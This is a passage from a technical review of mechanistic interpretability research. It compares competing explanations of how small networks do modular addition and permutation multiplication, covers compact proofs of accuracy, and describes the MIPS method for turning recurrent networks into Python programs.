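In the December paper, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examine the step that the May paper leaves open. They take all the first-layer neurons that share a frequency and treat their values before the ReLU as the coordinates of a point. Each input pair gives one point, and together the points trace a shape. If the neurons are simple, the shape depends on their phases.

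Expanding the formula for a simple neuron gives

cos ws cos wa + sin ws sin wa + cos wt cos wb + sin wt sin wb.

If s = t in every neuron, this simplifies to

cos ws (cos wa + cos wb) + sin ws (sin wa + sin wb).

Every neuron's value is then a mixture of the two quantities in brackets. These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, so the points fill a disc however many neurons there are. If the phases differ, the neurons preserve all four of cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. These four values give each input its own position on a circle, and the set of all pairs of positions is a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

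The network's design influences which shape appears. If the network adds the two embeddings first, each neuron receives only their sum and has to treat both inputs alike, which gives a disc. If the network receives the embeddings side by side, the neurons can set the two phases independently. There is no sharp boundary between the shapes, since nearly equal phases produce a torus so flat that it is almost a disc.

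In the Clock, the points would instead form a circle with coordinates cos w(a+b) and sin w(a+b). These contain products such as cos wa cos wb, which a simple neuron doesn't have. The theorem therefore excludes the Clock by assuming simple neurons, so the claim that the Clock doesn't occur in practice depends on how well real neurons fit that assumption.

### Phase alignment and Betti numbers

To compare many networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues train a network, choose one of its neurons at random and record the input pair that activates it most. If the neuron's phases are equal, that pair has a = b. They repeat this over many networks and call the result a phase alignment distribution.

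They applied it to four designs: transformers with constant attention, transformers with ordinary attention, MLPs that add the embeddings, and MLPs that receive them side by side. In the results section, they describe 703 networks drawn from the four designs, which seems to be the total. But according to two appendices, they trained 703 networks of each design, which would make 2,812.

In the first three designs, the recorded pairs mostly lay on or near the line a = b, but in the side-by-side MLPs they were widely spread. The team compared the distributions of pairs using maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions match. The discrepancy was 0.03 between the two attention designs, about 0.1 between either of them and the MLPs that add embeddings, and 0.17 to 0.29 between the side-by-side MLPs and the other three designs. Even the small difference between the two attention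 designs was statistically significant.

For networks with up to three layers, the team used Betti numbers, which count a shape's separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollows, in that order. A disc has Betti numbers (1, 0, 0), a circle has (1, 1, 0) and a torus has (1, 2, 1). A program estimated the Betti numbers from the 3,481 points that the input pairs produce.

The first layer mostly formed a disc in the same three designs and a torus in the side-by-side MLPs. Later layers mostly formed discs or circles. The program also labeled some shapes in the logits as discs, but every one the team checked by hand was a ring with a hole too small for the program to detect.

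These measurements are good evidence about the shape of a representation but weaker evidence about the algorithm. Betti numbers ignore size and position, and networks can produce the same shape in different ways or use it differently afterwards. In the short abstract *The Geometry and Topology of Modular Addition Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues conclude that the Clock and Pizza are equivalent representations because their topology and geometry match. Even if the representations are equivalent, the networks could still differ in how they compute.

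### The same two models, measured at different places

The most direct evidence comes from the models that Zhong and colleagues published in 2023. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded Model A, the Pizza, and Model B, the Clock, and examined one group of neurons in each. In Model B's group (k = 21), two directions explained more than 99 per cent of the variance, and the points formed a disc almost identical to Model A's. After the ReLU, the group's total activity was strongest when a and b were equal and fell as they moved apart. Zhong and colleagues had treated that kind of dependence on the difference between a and b as the mark of a Pizza, though they measured it in the logits.

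| Measurement | Where | Model A (Pizza) | Model B (Clock) | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape for one frequency | First MLP layer, before ReLU | Disc | Disc | Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
| Total activity for one frequency | First MLP layer, after ReLU | Highest when a = b | Highest when a = b | Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
| Distance irrelevance | Correct logits | 0.17 | 0.85 | Zhong and colleagues |
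| Gradient symmetricity | From embeddings to logits | 99.37% | 33.36% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Accuracy after circle isolation | Final answers | Zero at some differences | Same at all differences | Zhong and colleagues |

These results don't contradict each other, because the two teams measured different parts of the network. But they are hard to reconcile if the disc is all Model B uses. On its circle with k = 21, two numbers that differ by 7 are almost opposite, and their midpoint is only about 3 per cent of the radius from the centre. The pairs 0 + 7 and 1 + 8 therefore give almost the same input to a group of neurons that receives only the disc. Model A has this weakness on its own circles and fails at particular differences after isolation. Model B does not fail this way, so it probably has another source of information about the sum.

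There are two plausible sources. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that some first-layer neurons in ordinary-attention networks combine the simple waves with a wave in a + b, and they conclude that attention acts as a weak nonlinear layer. Attention also writes its output to the residual stream, so some of that output can reach the logits without passing through the MLP. It is unknown how much either source contributes in Model B. If the contribution is large, Model B does some of the Clock's multiplication, and the 2023 label describes a real difference.

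The team makes a more moderate claim in another abstract. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues) reports that networks with either attention design have Pizza neurons in the first layer and Clock interactions in later layers and logits. This fits the evidence better than the claim that the Clock doesn't occur.

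In an appendix to the December paper, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues re-examine the 2023 metrics. They calculated gradient symmetricity over every combination of two inputs and an answer, whereas Zhong and colleagues had sampled 100 combinations. The two kinds of MLP fell at opposite extremes on both metrics, and the ordinary-attention networks were spread widely between them. They conclude that the metrics detect whether a neuron's two phases differ, and that neither metric always separates constant from ordinary attention.

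They call the gap between the two attention designs small. The discrepancy was 0.21 for distance irrelevance but 0.775 for gradient symmetricity, which their table lists as a very strong difference. In the same appendix, they conclude that both designs are "far from vector addition", although in the main text they describe the first layer of both as a vector-addition disc.

The 2023 results also give reason to expect some overlap between the designs. Zhong and colleagues classified networks by their behaviour and had already found the Pizza algorithm in a wide network with ordinary attention. If an ordinary-attention network can learn either algorithm, the two designs can overlap on every metric even if the algorithms are distinct. The December networks were also trained with different settings, including the batch size, the share of data used and the form of weight decay, so their statistics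 may not carry over to the 2023 networks.

### Networks without circular embeddings

Most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained failed their circularity test, and the dispute over Clock and Pizza doesn't directly cover these networks. McCracken and colleagues claim in an appendix to have answered all the open questions about them. They found that plotting two principal components against each other gives a circle if the components have the same frequency and a Lissajous curve if they don't. In one MLP trained modulo 91, for example, the first two components had frequency 35 and the next two had frequency 8. Plotting the first against the third gave a non-circular curve, even though each pair with the same frequency formed a circle.

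This explains some odd-looking plots, but not why a network would fail the test. Circularity scores each component separately, so a network whose first four components are clean waves gets a high score, whatever their frequencies. To find out whether the networks that failed also use simple neurons, someone would have to examine them directly.

### Work in 2026

Several later papers study how training produces the waves, and some of their findings are relevant to whether there is a common mechanism. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained networks that add the inputs before the hidden layer, so every neuron treats both inputs alike. With modulus 23 and 512 neurons, the network used all 11 frequencies, and its neurons had the same doubled and evenly spread phases that Yip and colleagues had found. He, Wang and colleagues prove that this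 arrangement makes the neurons' errors cancel, as in a majority vote.

In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), ReLU networks had a separate phase for each input, and the output phase was the sum of the two. The doubled phase is the case where both input phases are equal, so one rule covers disc and torus networks. The input weights were closer to square waves, which jump between two values, than to smooth waves. The experimenters also took the phases from networks trained on so many wrong labels that their accuracy was only 0.40 per cent. Idealised networks built with those phases reached 95.8 per cent accuracy, so the phases captured most of what accurate addition required.

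This supports a shared description of the neurons but doesn't explain why training produces waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) makes this point and looks for the cause in the training data and the gradients they produce. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) argues that the output weights form a circle first and then pull the embeddings into the same plane. Neither explanation depends on whether the network later uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.

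### One algorithm or two

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an algorithm. Nanda et al. and Zhong et al. use the word for the computation on one circle, while McCracken et al. use it for the strategy of the whole network. So there can be two algorithms in the first sense and one in the second.

A description can also be so general that every successful network fits it. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues propose that all four designs approximate the same map from a torus to a circle and differ only in the intermediate shapes they pass through. The torus represents the pairs of inputs and the circle represents the answers. Once the numbers lie on circles, this map is therefore modular addition itself, and its formula is the pair of trigonometric identities in the Clock's second step. We learn little about how two networks work from knowing that both compute this map.

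The useful level of description depends on what someone wants to predict. The abstract algorithm is enough to estimate how many frequencies a network will need for a larger modulus. *Attacking the Representation Manifold* uses the torus-to-circle map to predict which small changes to the embeddings will make a network give wrong answers. It predicted that efficient attacks would target the frequencies the network uses, and experiments confirmed this.

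Predicting which sums will fail after circle isolation requires the finer distinction between Clock and Pizza. Proving a limit on a network's error, as Yip and colleagues did, requires knowing the phases of individual neurons.

The case for universality also depends on the level of description. A catalogue of abstract algorithms might need only one entry for modular addition, but a catalogue of first-layer shapes needs at least the disc and the torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues allow for both shapes by asking whether networks learn "either a universal manifold, or linear projections of it", since the disc is a projection of the torus. This hypothesis is weaker than the claim that networks converge on the same representation, but it still rules out many possible solutions.

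McCracken and colleagues also conjecture that approximate cosets will describe networks trained on any group multiplication, a family of operations that includes modular addition. Their experiments cover only modular addition. For other groups, they rely on another team's finding of coset circuits in networks that combine permutations.

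## Group multiplication, where rival explanations were put to a proof

Modular addition is one of many group multiplication tasks. Another is combining permutations, which are rearrangements of a list. Two teams studied the same kind of network on this task and reported different algorithms. Unlike in addition, the order matters when combining permutations. Swapping the first two items of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, but doing the swaps in the other order gives CAB.

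A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements. The rule must give the same result however we bracket a longer product, one element must leave every element unchanged when combined with it, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The numbers 0 to 58 form a group under addition modulo 59, and the 120 permutations of five items form a group called S₅. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) uses S₅ as its main case because every finite group is contained in some group of permutations. The network receives two permutations, a and b, and must pick the product ab (b first, then a) from the 120 possible answers. It has a separate embedding for each input and one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons.

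### Permutations as matrices

A representation, in the mathematical sense, assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a of a group so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues reported has three steps:

1. Turn the inputs into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Give each possible answer c the trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹ as its score. The trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal.

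The simplest representation of S₅ uses 5-by-5 matrices of zeros and ones, in which a one in row i and column j means the item in place j moves to place i. The trace of such a matrix is the number of items that don't move. If c is the right answer, the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, which has trace 5. For any other c, the product moves at least two items, so its trace is at most 3.

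For modular addition, ρ(a) can be the 2-by-2 matrix that rotates the plane by the angle wa. The product ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹ then rotates it by w(a+b−c). Both diagonal entries of the product are cos w(a+b−c), so they sum to a score of 2cos w(a+b−c), twice the Clock's. Each frequency of the Clock is one representation of the group, so Chughtai and colleagues had generalized the Clock from modular addition to every finite group.

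The network's scores, or logits, fitted the template well. S₅ has seven irreducible representations, which are those that don't split into smaller ones. The team's main network used two of them: a 4-by-4 version of the matrices above, called the standard representation, and a 1-by-1 version called the sign. The traces from these two explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits. The embeddings had rank 17 out of a possible 120, which matches the 16 entries of the 4-by-4 matrix plus the single entry of the sign.

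The evidence for the multiplication step was harder to interpret. In the neurons for the standard representation, the entries of ρ(ab) explained only 11.3 per cent of the variance, while those of ρ(a) and ρ(b) explained 76.7 per cent. But removing the ρ(ab) part raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55, and removing the rest had no effect. Chughtai and colleagues showed how ReLU neurons could multiply 1-by-1 matrices, but did not show how they could multiply larger ones.

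They repeated the analysis on seven groups and found the same algorithm each time, though networks with different random starting weights used different representations. They took this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

### Coset circuits

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated this set-up for permutations of five and six items and came to a different conclusion. They built their explanation up from the network's individual parts. In a histogram of one neuron's values before the ReLU, the values clustered at a few points, each corresponding to a coset.

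Cosets of permutations generalise the sets of numbers with a common remainder. A subgroup is a subset that is itself a group, such as the permutations that leave place 5 alone. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed permutation gives a coset, such as the permutations that move the item in place 5 to place 1. S₅ has only 156 subgroups, so a program could test every neuron against each one. Over 99 per cent of neurons concentrated to some degree on the cosets of a subgroup, and most of those neurons had almost identical values within each coset.

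The smallest case uses only two cosets. We can build any permutation from swaps of two items, and the number of swaps is either always even or always odd. Sixty of the 120 permutations are even, with sign +1, and sixty are odd, with sign −1. The sign of a product is the product of the signs, and two neurons are enough to compute it:

- N₁ = ReLU(sign of a − sign of b)
- N₂ = ReLU(sign of b − sign of a)

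| a | b | N₁ | N₂ | Product ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 0 | 0 | Even |
| Odd | Odd | 0 | 0 | Even |
| Even | Odd | 2 | 0 | Odd |
| Odd | Even | 0 | 2 | Odd |

If either neuron is active, the product is odd, and if both are inactive, it is even. Either way, the network can rule out 60 of the 120 answers. The two accounts are equivalent here because the 1-by-1 matrices are these signs. Stander and colleagues accept that the network multiplies signs, but they found no evidence that it multiplies larger matrices.

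In their account, the other neurons test where items go. One, for example, tests whether ab moves the item in place 5 to place 1. Permutation b moves that item to some middle place, and a must then move it from there to place 1. The network assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five middle places. The neuron takes the value of the place whose item a moves to place 1, and subtracts the value of the place where b puts the item from place 5. If both are place 2, the result is 2 − 2 = 0. If a instead moves the item in place 4 to place 1, the result is −2 − 2 = −4. The result is zero exactly when the two places match, so a nonzero result rules out every answer that moves the item in place 5 to place 1. There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of places, and together they identify the product.

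This account also explains why the logits looked like traces. A wrong answer c passes more of the tests if it puts more items where ab puts them, and the number of those items is the trace of the 5-by-5 matrix for abc⁻¹. The fit to the logits, the first team's most direct evidence, therefore doesn't distinguish between the two accounts.

### What both accounts missed

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not worked out how the neurons work together. In every network the paper examined, each neuron used a single irreducible representation and was nearly constant on cosets.

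The missing structure is a ρ-set, Wu and colleagues' term for a set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange among themselves. For the standard representation of S₅, it consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each item being permuted. In a network trained on permutations of four items, they recovered a ρ-set from the weights that formed the four corners of a tetrahedron. Each neuron uses one vector from the set for each of the two inputs, and there is a neuron for every pair of vectors. All the neurons also share one further vector.

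For S₅ this gives 5 × 5 = 25 neurons, which match the 25 tests above. The values of the middle places come from the shared vector, so all 25 neurons must use the same five values. Under the coset account, each neuron could have its own values, and the output weights were hardly constrained.

Each neuron lowers the score of every answer that makes the move it tests for, in proportion to the neuron's activity. The neurons for all five of the right answer's moves are at zero, so it loses nothing. With the values above, a wrong answer that swaps the items b put in places 1 and 2 loses 4 − 2 = 2, and one that swaps the items in places 1 and 5 loses 4 − (−4) = 8. Every wrong answer loses at least 2, because it must replace at least one middle place with another of higher value. The loss depends only on how the answer differs from the right one, so the right answer wins by the same margin for all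 14,400 input pairs.

The traces would give these two wrong answers the same score, since each misplaces two items. The difference may be part of the variance in the logits that the traces did not explain.

The ρ-sets also solve a puzzle from the first paper. S₅ has two irreducible representations with 4-by-4 matrices, and networks learned the standard one much more often. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other, so complete circuits need 25 and 100 neurons respectively. In the first team's experiments, the frequency with which networks learned a representation tracked the size of its smallest ρ-set rather than the size of its matrices.

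Wu and colleagues also worked partly from a template. They guessed how a neuron's output weights depend on its input weights by analogy with the doubled phases that Yip and colleagues had found in modular addition. They found the rest by fitting matrices to the neurons and looking for patterns in those matrices.

### Turning the explanation into a proof

To test their account, Wu and colleagues used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which introduced it on small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. An explanation should make it possible to prove that the network is accurate with less work than running it on every input. For S₅, a program called a verifier does this in four steps:

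1. It takes the network's weights and a label for each neuron, and builds an idealised network that runs the ρ-set circuit exactly.
2. It computes the margin by which the right answer wins in the idealised network. The margin is the same for all inputs, so one run is enough.
3. For each input pair, it calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
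4. It counts the input pairs for which the margin exceeds this limit. The real network must get these right.

The share of pairs counted is a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy even if the labels are wrong, because wrong labels produce an idealised network unlike the real one, which lowers the bound.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. Checking every input took 2.20 seconds on average, and the verifier took 0.75 seconds. The verifier guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks. The average lower bound on accuracy was 50.4 per cent, with roughly half the networks near 100 per cent and most of the others at zero.

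They also built a verifier for the coset account, and its bound was zero for every network. They give no separate figure for the matrix account, but say neither earlier explanation gave them a useful bound.

In the 45 of 100 networks where their own ρ-set account scored zero, Wu and colleagues found by inspection that the account was wrong. Either the neurons didn't share a single vector, or some of the pairs of vectors had no neuron. The average bound for the other 55 networks was 91.7 per cent. All 100 networks had passed the earlier teams' tests on single neurons, so without the proofs Wu and colleagues might have counted every one as explained.

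### The same interventions on a different algorithm

Stander and colleagues tested their account with interventions on 128 networks. They swapped the two embeddings, flipped signs, added noise, and replaced the ReLU with an absolute value. The results matched their predictions. They thought the absolute value result was especially strong evidence, because the change lowered the loss and the matrix account gave no reason to expect that.

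Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only zero, so these networks cannot use exact cosets.

| Intervention | Accuracy on S₅ (Stander and colleagues) | Accuracy modulo 53 (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
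| Flip the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Flip the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Absolute value instead of ReLU | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every intervention had an effect in the same direction. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss here too, but for a reason that has little to do with cosets. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the x/2 terms cancel when the network sums its neurons. Using |x| therefore roughly doubles every score, which lowers the loss of any network that is already accurate. McCracken and colleagues would describe the modulo 53 networks as using approximate cosets, so the two kinds of network may have something in common. But the interventions can't show that a network uses the exact cosets of the original account.

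An intervention tests one prediction at a time, which several algorithms may share. A proof must cover the whole computation, and anything the explanation leaves out makes the bound worse. Proofs also measure simplicity, which ablation does not. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a philosophical framework for judging interpretability work, recommends compact proofs because they measure accuracy and simplicity together.

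### What a weak bound means

A bound of zero has at least three possible causes. The explanation may be wrong, it may be right but incomplete, or the person who turned it into a proof may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the last possibility for their coset verifier. The verifier used the worst case for any quantity the coset explanation did not specify. They were also formalizing a rival explanation, and its supporters might have found a better proof.

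The zeros therefore don't refute the coset account. Its central observation held in every network that Wu and colleagues examined, and their own account predicts it. Both earlier accounts were incomplete. The coset account left out the shared values, the output weights and the role of the bias, a fixed amount that the network adds to each score, while the matrix account left out the ReLU step. McCracken and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the coset result had refuted the first team's claim of universality, but this seems too strong, since each neuron does use only one representation.

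A strong bound is much better evidence, because a wrong explanation is unlikely to produce one by luck. But the bound proves only the property the verifier was built to check. Wu and colleagues tried to adapt their proofs to bound the loss instead of the accuracy and got no meaningful result.

### What the proofs cost

The threefold speed-up doesn't include the time spent finding the explanation. A program labelled the neurons, but one of its steps was so fragile that Wu and colleagues ran it several times for each network and kept the labels with the best bound. This is legitimate because any labels give a valid bound, but the repeated runs take time. For networks this small, checking every input is also fast and gives the exact accuracy, so the proof is useful mainly as a test of the explanation. Its speed advantage grows with the size of the group. For a fixed number of neurons, the time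 needed to check every input grows with the cube of the number of group elements, while the verifier's time grows with the square.

The method worked less well on other groups. The ρ-set account failed in 48 per cent of networks trained on permutations of four items and in 78 per cent of those trained on the even permutations of five items.

A bigger drawback is that researchers must write the proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations across many layers into features. On small language models, the method gave useful bounds for single MLP layers but not for a whole model. Errors accumulate from layer to layer, and the bound must allow for all of them adding up in the same direction unless the proof rules that out. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance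 via Mechanistic Interpretability* had already identified such errors as a key obstacle.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) automates a different kind of proof. Its methods find circuits in vision models and guarantee that each circuit agrees with the full model over a continuous range of inputs. This establishes which parts of the model are sufficient, but someone still has to work out which algorithm those parts run.

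### Later work on why networks learn representations

Part of the unified account now has a theoretical basis. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that, for any finite group, training drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation, and that the neuron's matrices take the simple form Wu and colleagues had observed, in which two vectors determine each matrix. The proof applies to networks that square their inputs instead of using ReLU, train on every pair and start with very small outputs. It doesn't cover ρ-sets, so it doesn't explain why the neurons concentrate on cosets.

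It also doesn't show which representations a network will learn. In experiments with wide networks of this kind, He and colleagues found that representations with larger matrices were more common, because random starting weights give them an early advantage. But in the first team's 50 networks on S₅, the largest representation never appeared. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey of open problems for mathematicians, notes that researchers still find out which representations a network uses only after training it.

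*Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) extends the matrix template to multiplication with a modulus that isn't prime. The template doesn't apply directly because some numbers have no inverse, so they don't form a group under multiplication. The paper divides the numbers into separate classes that each have their own inverses, and finds that matrix-style computation within these classes explains a substantial part of a transformer's logits.

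## Turning small recurrent networks into code automatically

In the work on modular addition and group multiplication, people had to find the algorithm, even when a program checked it afterwards. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tried to automate the finding as well. Their method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), trains a small recurrent network on a task and converts the network into a short Python program without anyone inspecting it. Recurrent networks already work like a program with a loop.

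### Hidden states as memory

A recurrent network reads its input one symbol at a time. After each symbol it updates a vector called the hidden state, which is its only memory of what came before. Two functions define the network:

- h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t) gives the new hidden state from the old one and the current symbol.
- y_t = g(h_t) gives the output.

In the running parity task, the network should output 1 if the number of ones it has read so far is odd and 0 if that number is even. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the correct outputs are 1, 1, 0, 1. The task requires only one bit of memory, which flips after a 1 and stays the same after a 0. A machine like this, with a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them, is called a finite automaton.

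A hidden state is a list of decimal numbers, so it could take a practically unlimited number of values. After training, though, the states often fall into a few tight clusters. If each pair of cluster and symbol always leads to the same next cluster, we can replace f with a lookup table. For parity, the table has four entries, one for each combination of two clusters and two symbols.

### Automata from the early 1990s

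Researchers were extracting automata from recurrent networks decades before MIPS. One example is *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (Giles, Miller and colleagues, 1992). The same team ran a blind test in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*. A program generated random rules for accepting or rejecting strings of zeros and ones, and the team trained networks on 1,000 strings without looking at the rules.

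To extract an automaton, they cut each hidden neuron's range into equal parts, which divided the hidden space into boxes. They treated every box the network visited as a state and recorded which box each symbol led to from there. They merged states that would give the same answers whatever symbols came next. Coarser and finer boxes gave different automata, so they picked the smallest one that recurred across networks. It had ten states and matched the secret rules exactly.

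The automaton also classified all 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols correctly, while every network it came from misclassified some, though usually less than 1 per cent. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, attribute such errors to unstable hidden states, which make networks perform worse on long strings.

Extracting a finite automaton isn't always possible, even in principle, because recurrent networks can learn languages that no finite automaton can recognise (Blair and Pollack, 1995, *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*). A list of states can also be too long to read. To add up the last five numbers in a sequence, each between 0 and 99, an automaton has to distinguish 10 billion possible combinations, while a program can do it with five variables and one sum.

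### From a trained network to a program

To find those variables and formulas, MIPS first searches for the smallest network that can do the task. It trains five networks at each size, from different random starting weights, and increases the size until one of them gets every test example right. Then it searches back down for the smallest size that works.

Even a tiny network's weights tend to look random, partly because we can rotate, stretch or skew the hidden space without changing the outputs, as long as we adjust the surrounding weights to compensate. Training settles on one of these equivalent versions more or less by chance. MIPS converts that version to a simpler one in which the hidden dimensions interact as little as possible, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

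This simplification makes the program for summing the last five numbers much easier to understand. Without it, the program has update rules such as b − c − d − e + x + 480. The simplified program moves each number along a row of five variables and outputs a + b + c + d + e.

Next, MIPS turns the hidden states into integers or bits. If the network stores integers, its hidden states lie on a regular grid, which may be skewed and have gaps. For example, the one-dimensional states 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 differ by multiples of 1.5, so they can represent 1, 2, 4 and 5. If the network stores bits, the states form clusters, four for two bits and eight for three. MIPS tries every way of labelling the clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program.

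In the last step, MIPS tries to find formulas that reproduce the lookup table. For bits, it can always write out a logical formula case by case, but it also looks for a shorter one based on how many of the bits are 1. For integers, it tries a linear formula first. If that fails, it tries every formula of up to six symbols, built from ten operations such as addition, remainder and absolute value. It then puts the formulas inside a ready-made loop.

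### Binary addition, from clusters to code

To add two binary numbers, the network reads them from the right, one pair of bits at a time. When Michaud and colleagues plotted about 10,000 of its hidden states, the points formed four tight clusters at the corners of a parallelogram. MIPS read these as two bits, a and b. With c and d as the incoming bits, it found these rules:

- new a = b XOR c XOR d, which is 1 if an odd number of the three bits are 1
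- new b = 1 if b + c + d is more than 1, and 0 otherwise
- output = new a

The second bit, b, is the carry. Here is the program adding 6 (0110) and 3 (0011):

| Step | Bits read (c, d) | Carry in (b) | Total | Output (new a) | Carry out (new b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output, read from the bottom up, is 1001, which is 9. This is the ripple-carry adder, the binary version of the column addition children learn at school, and MIPS found it without being programmed to look for a carry.

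Michaud and colleagues translated the program into Dafny, a language designed for computer-checked proofs, and proved that it adds every pair of ten-bit numbers correctly. They had to write the annotations for the proof by hand. The proof covers the program but not the network.

*Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs* (Anselmi, 2026) proves a similar result for a network itself. The network's hidden state has just two numbers. Each step moves every group of hidden states well inside the region for the next group, so small errors can't build up and the network adds numbers of any length correctly. Training requires a specially designed loss, but can work with as few as 16 example sums.

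Some MIPS programs are correct but hard to read. Bitwise AND outputs 1 only if both incoming bits are 1, so it needs no memory. Yet the MIPS program for it has two state variables, and the rule for one of them lists six cases that depend on the previous state. The network had learned four states when two would have been enough. Merging equivalent states, as Giles and colleagues did, would have removed the extra ones.

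### What the method solved

MIPS solved 32 of the benchmark's 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had already dropped every task their networks failed to learn perfectly, so in the other 30 cases a network could do the task but MIPS couldn't turn the network into a working program.

The published version of the paper lists which kind of formula each task called for. Grouping Michaud and colleagues' results this way shows where the method was strong:

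| Formula needed | Tasks | Solved by MIPS | Solved by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, such as a running sum | 18 | 17 | 12 |
| Logical, such as parity | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| Found by trying short formulas, such as an absolute difference | 27 | 5 | 9 |
| Outside the method's expected range | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 32 | 30 |

MIPS solved nearly all the tasks with linear rules but failed on most of those where it had to search for a formula. It solved running addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8, although the rules differ only in one constant. It also failed on addition in every base from 3 to 7.

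Michaud and colleagues describe two main causes of failure. In some networks the hidden states almost formed a clean grid, but noise put a few wrong integers in the lookup table, and no short formula fits a table with errors. They think a person could still have spotted the rule. Other networks stored information as continuous quantities, so there was no finite set of states to find. This happened when the task was to report the most frequent number so far. Even a small network can be hard to explain, and one recurrent network with only 432 parameters remains unexplained.

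A task counted as solved if the program always gave the right answer, which doesn't directly test whether the network works the same way. The evidence that it does comes from how MIPS builds the program. The program's variables are labels for the network's real hidden states, and its formulas have to reproduce the network's transitions. Overwriting the hidden state would be a stronger test.

A January 2024 comparison gave GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, example inputs and outputs and three attempts at each task. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo didn't, and GPT-4 Turbo solved 11 that MIPS didn't. Language models now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so those 13 tasks are weak evidence of what they would miss today. GPT-4 Turbo also wasn't given the networks, so even a correct program from it would not have explained how any of them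 worked.

### How far the method does without templates

MIPS doesn't start from a candidate algorithm, which makes it more bottom-up than most of the work on modular addition. But it does use templates for the parts of an algorithm. The states must be bits or integers on a grid, the formulas must come from a short list, and everything has to fit into one loop. MIPS can't recover an algorithm that doesn't break down this way, even if the algorithm might look simple in another notation.

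For example, suppose a recurrent network kept a running total modulo 5 as one of five evenly spaced points on a circle, like the circles from modular addition. A person would recognise the pattern immediately, but MIPS would struggle because the points form a regular pentagon, and only regular polygons with three, four or six sides have corners that fit exactly on a flat grid. Someone could add circles to the list of allowed states, but only after learning that networks use them.

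Michaud and colleagues argue that MIPS could discover entirely new algorithms because it doesn't learn from human code. Its 32 successful programs follow familiar procedures, though some store values in unusual ways. In the program for the sum of the last two numbers, for example, one variable holds 99 minus the previous number. The team wrote the tasks by hand and they were simple, so they were unlikely to produce an unfamiliar algorithm.

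MIPS also selects the network it explains, by searching for the smallest one that works. That choice isn't available to someone who wants to understand an existing network.

### How a network comes to have few states

Larger networks can learn finite automata too, though with many unnecessary states. van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network with 100 hidden units on running parity, using every sequence of up to ten symbols. It gave correct answers on sequences of up to 10,000 symbols. Training did not penalise errors after the tenth symbol, so they wanted to know why the network still gave correct answers on longer sequences.

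They extracted an automaton after every pass through the data. At first the number of states grew until the automaton was a tree, with a separate state for each training sequence. Such a tree stores the answers for the training sequences but gives none for longer sequences. Then states began to merge. Once every transition led back to an existing state, the automaton was finite, and the network suddenly worked at all lengths. Giles and colleagues had seen the number of states rise and then fall in one of their networks decades earlier.

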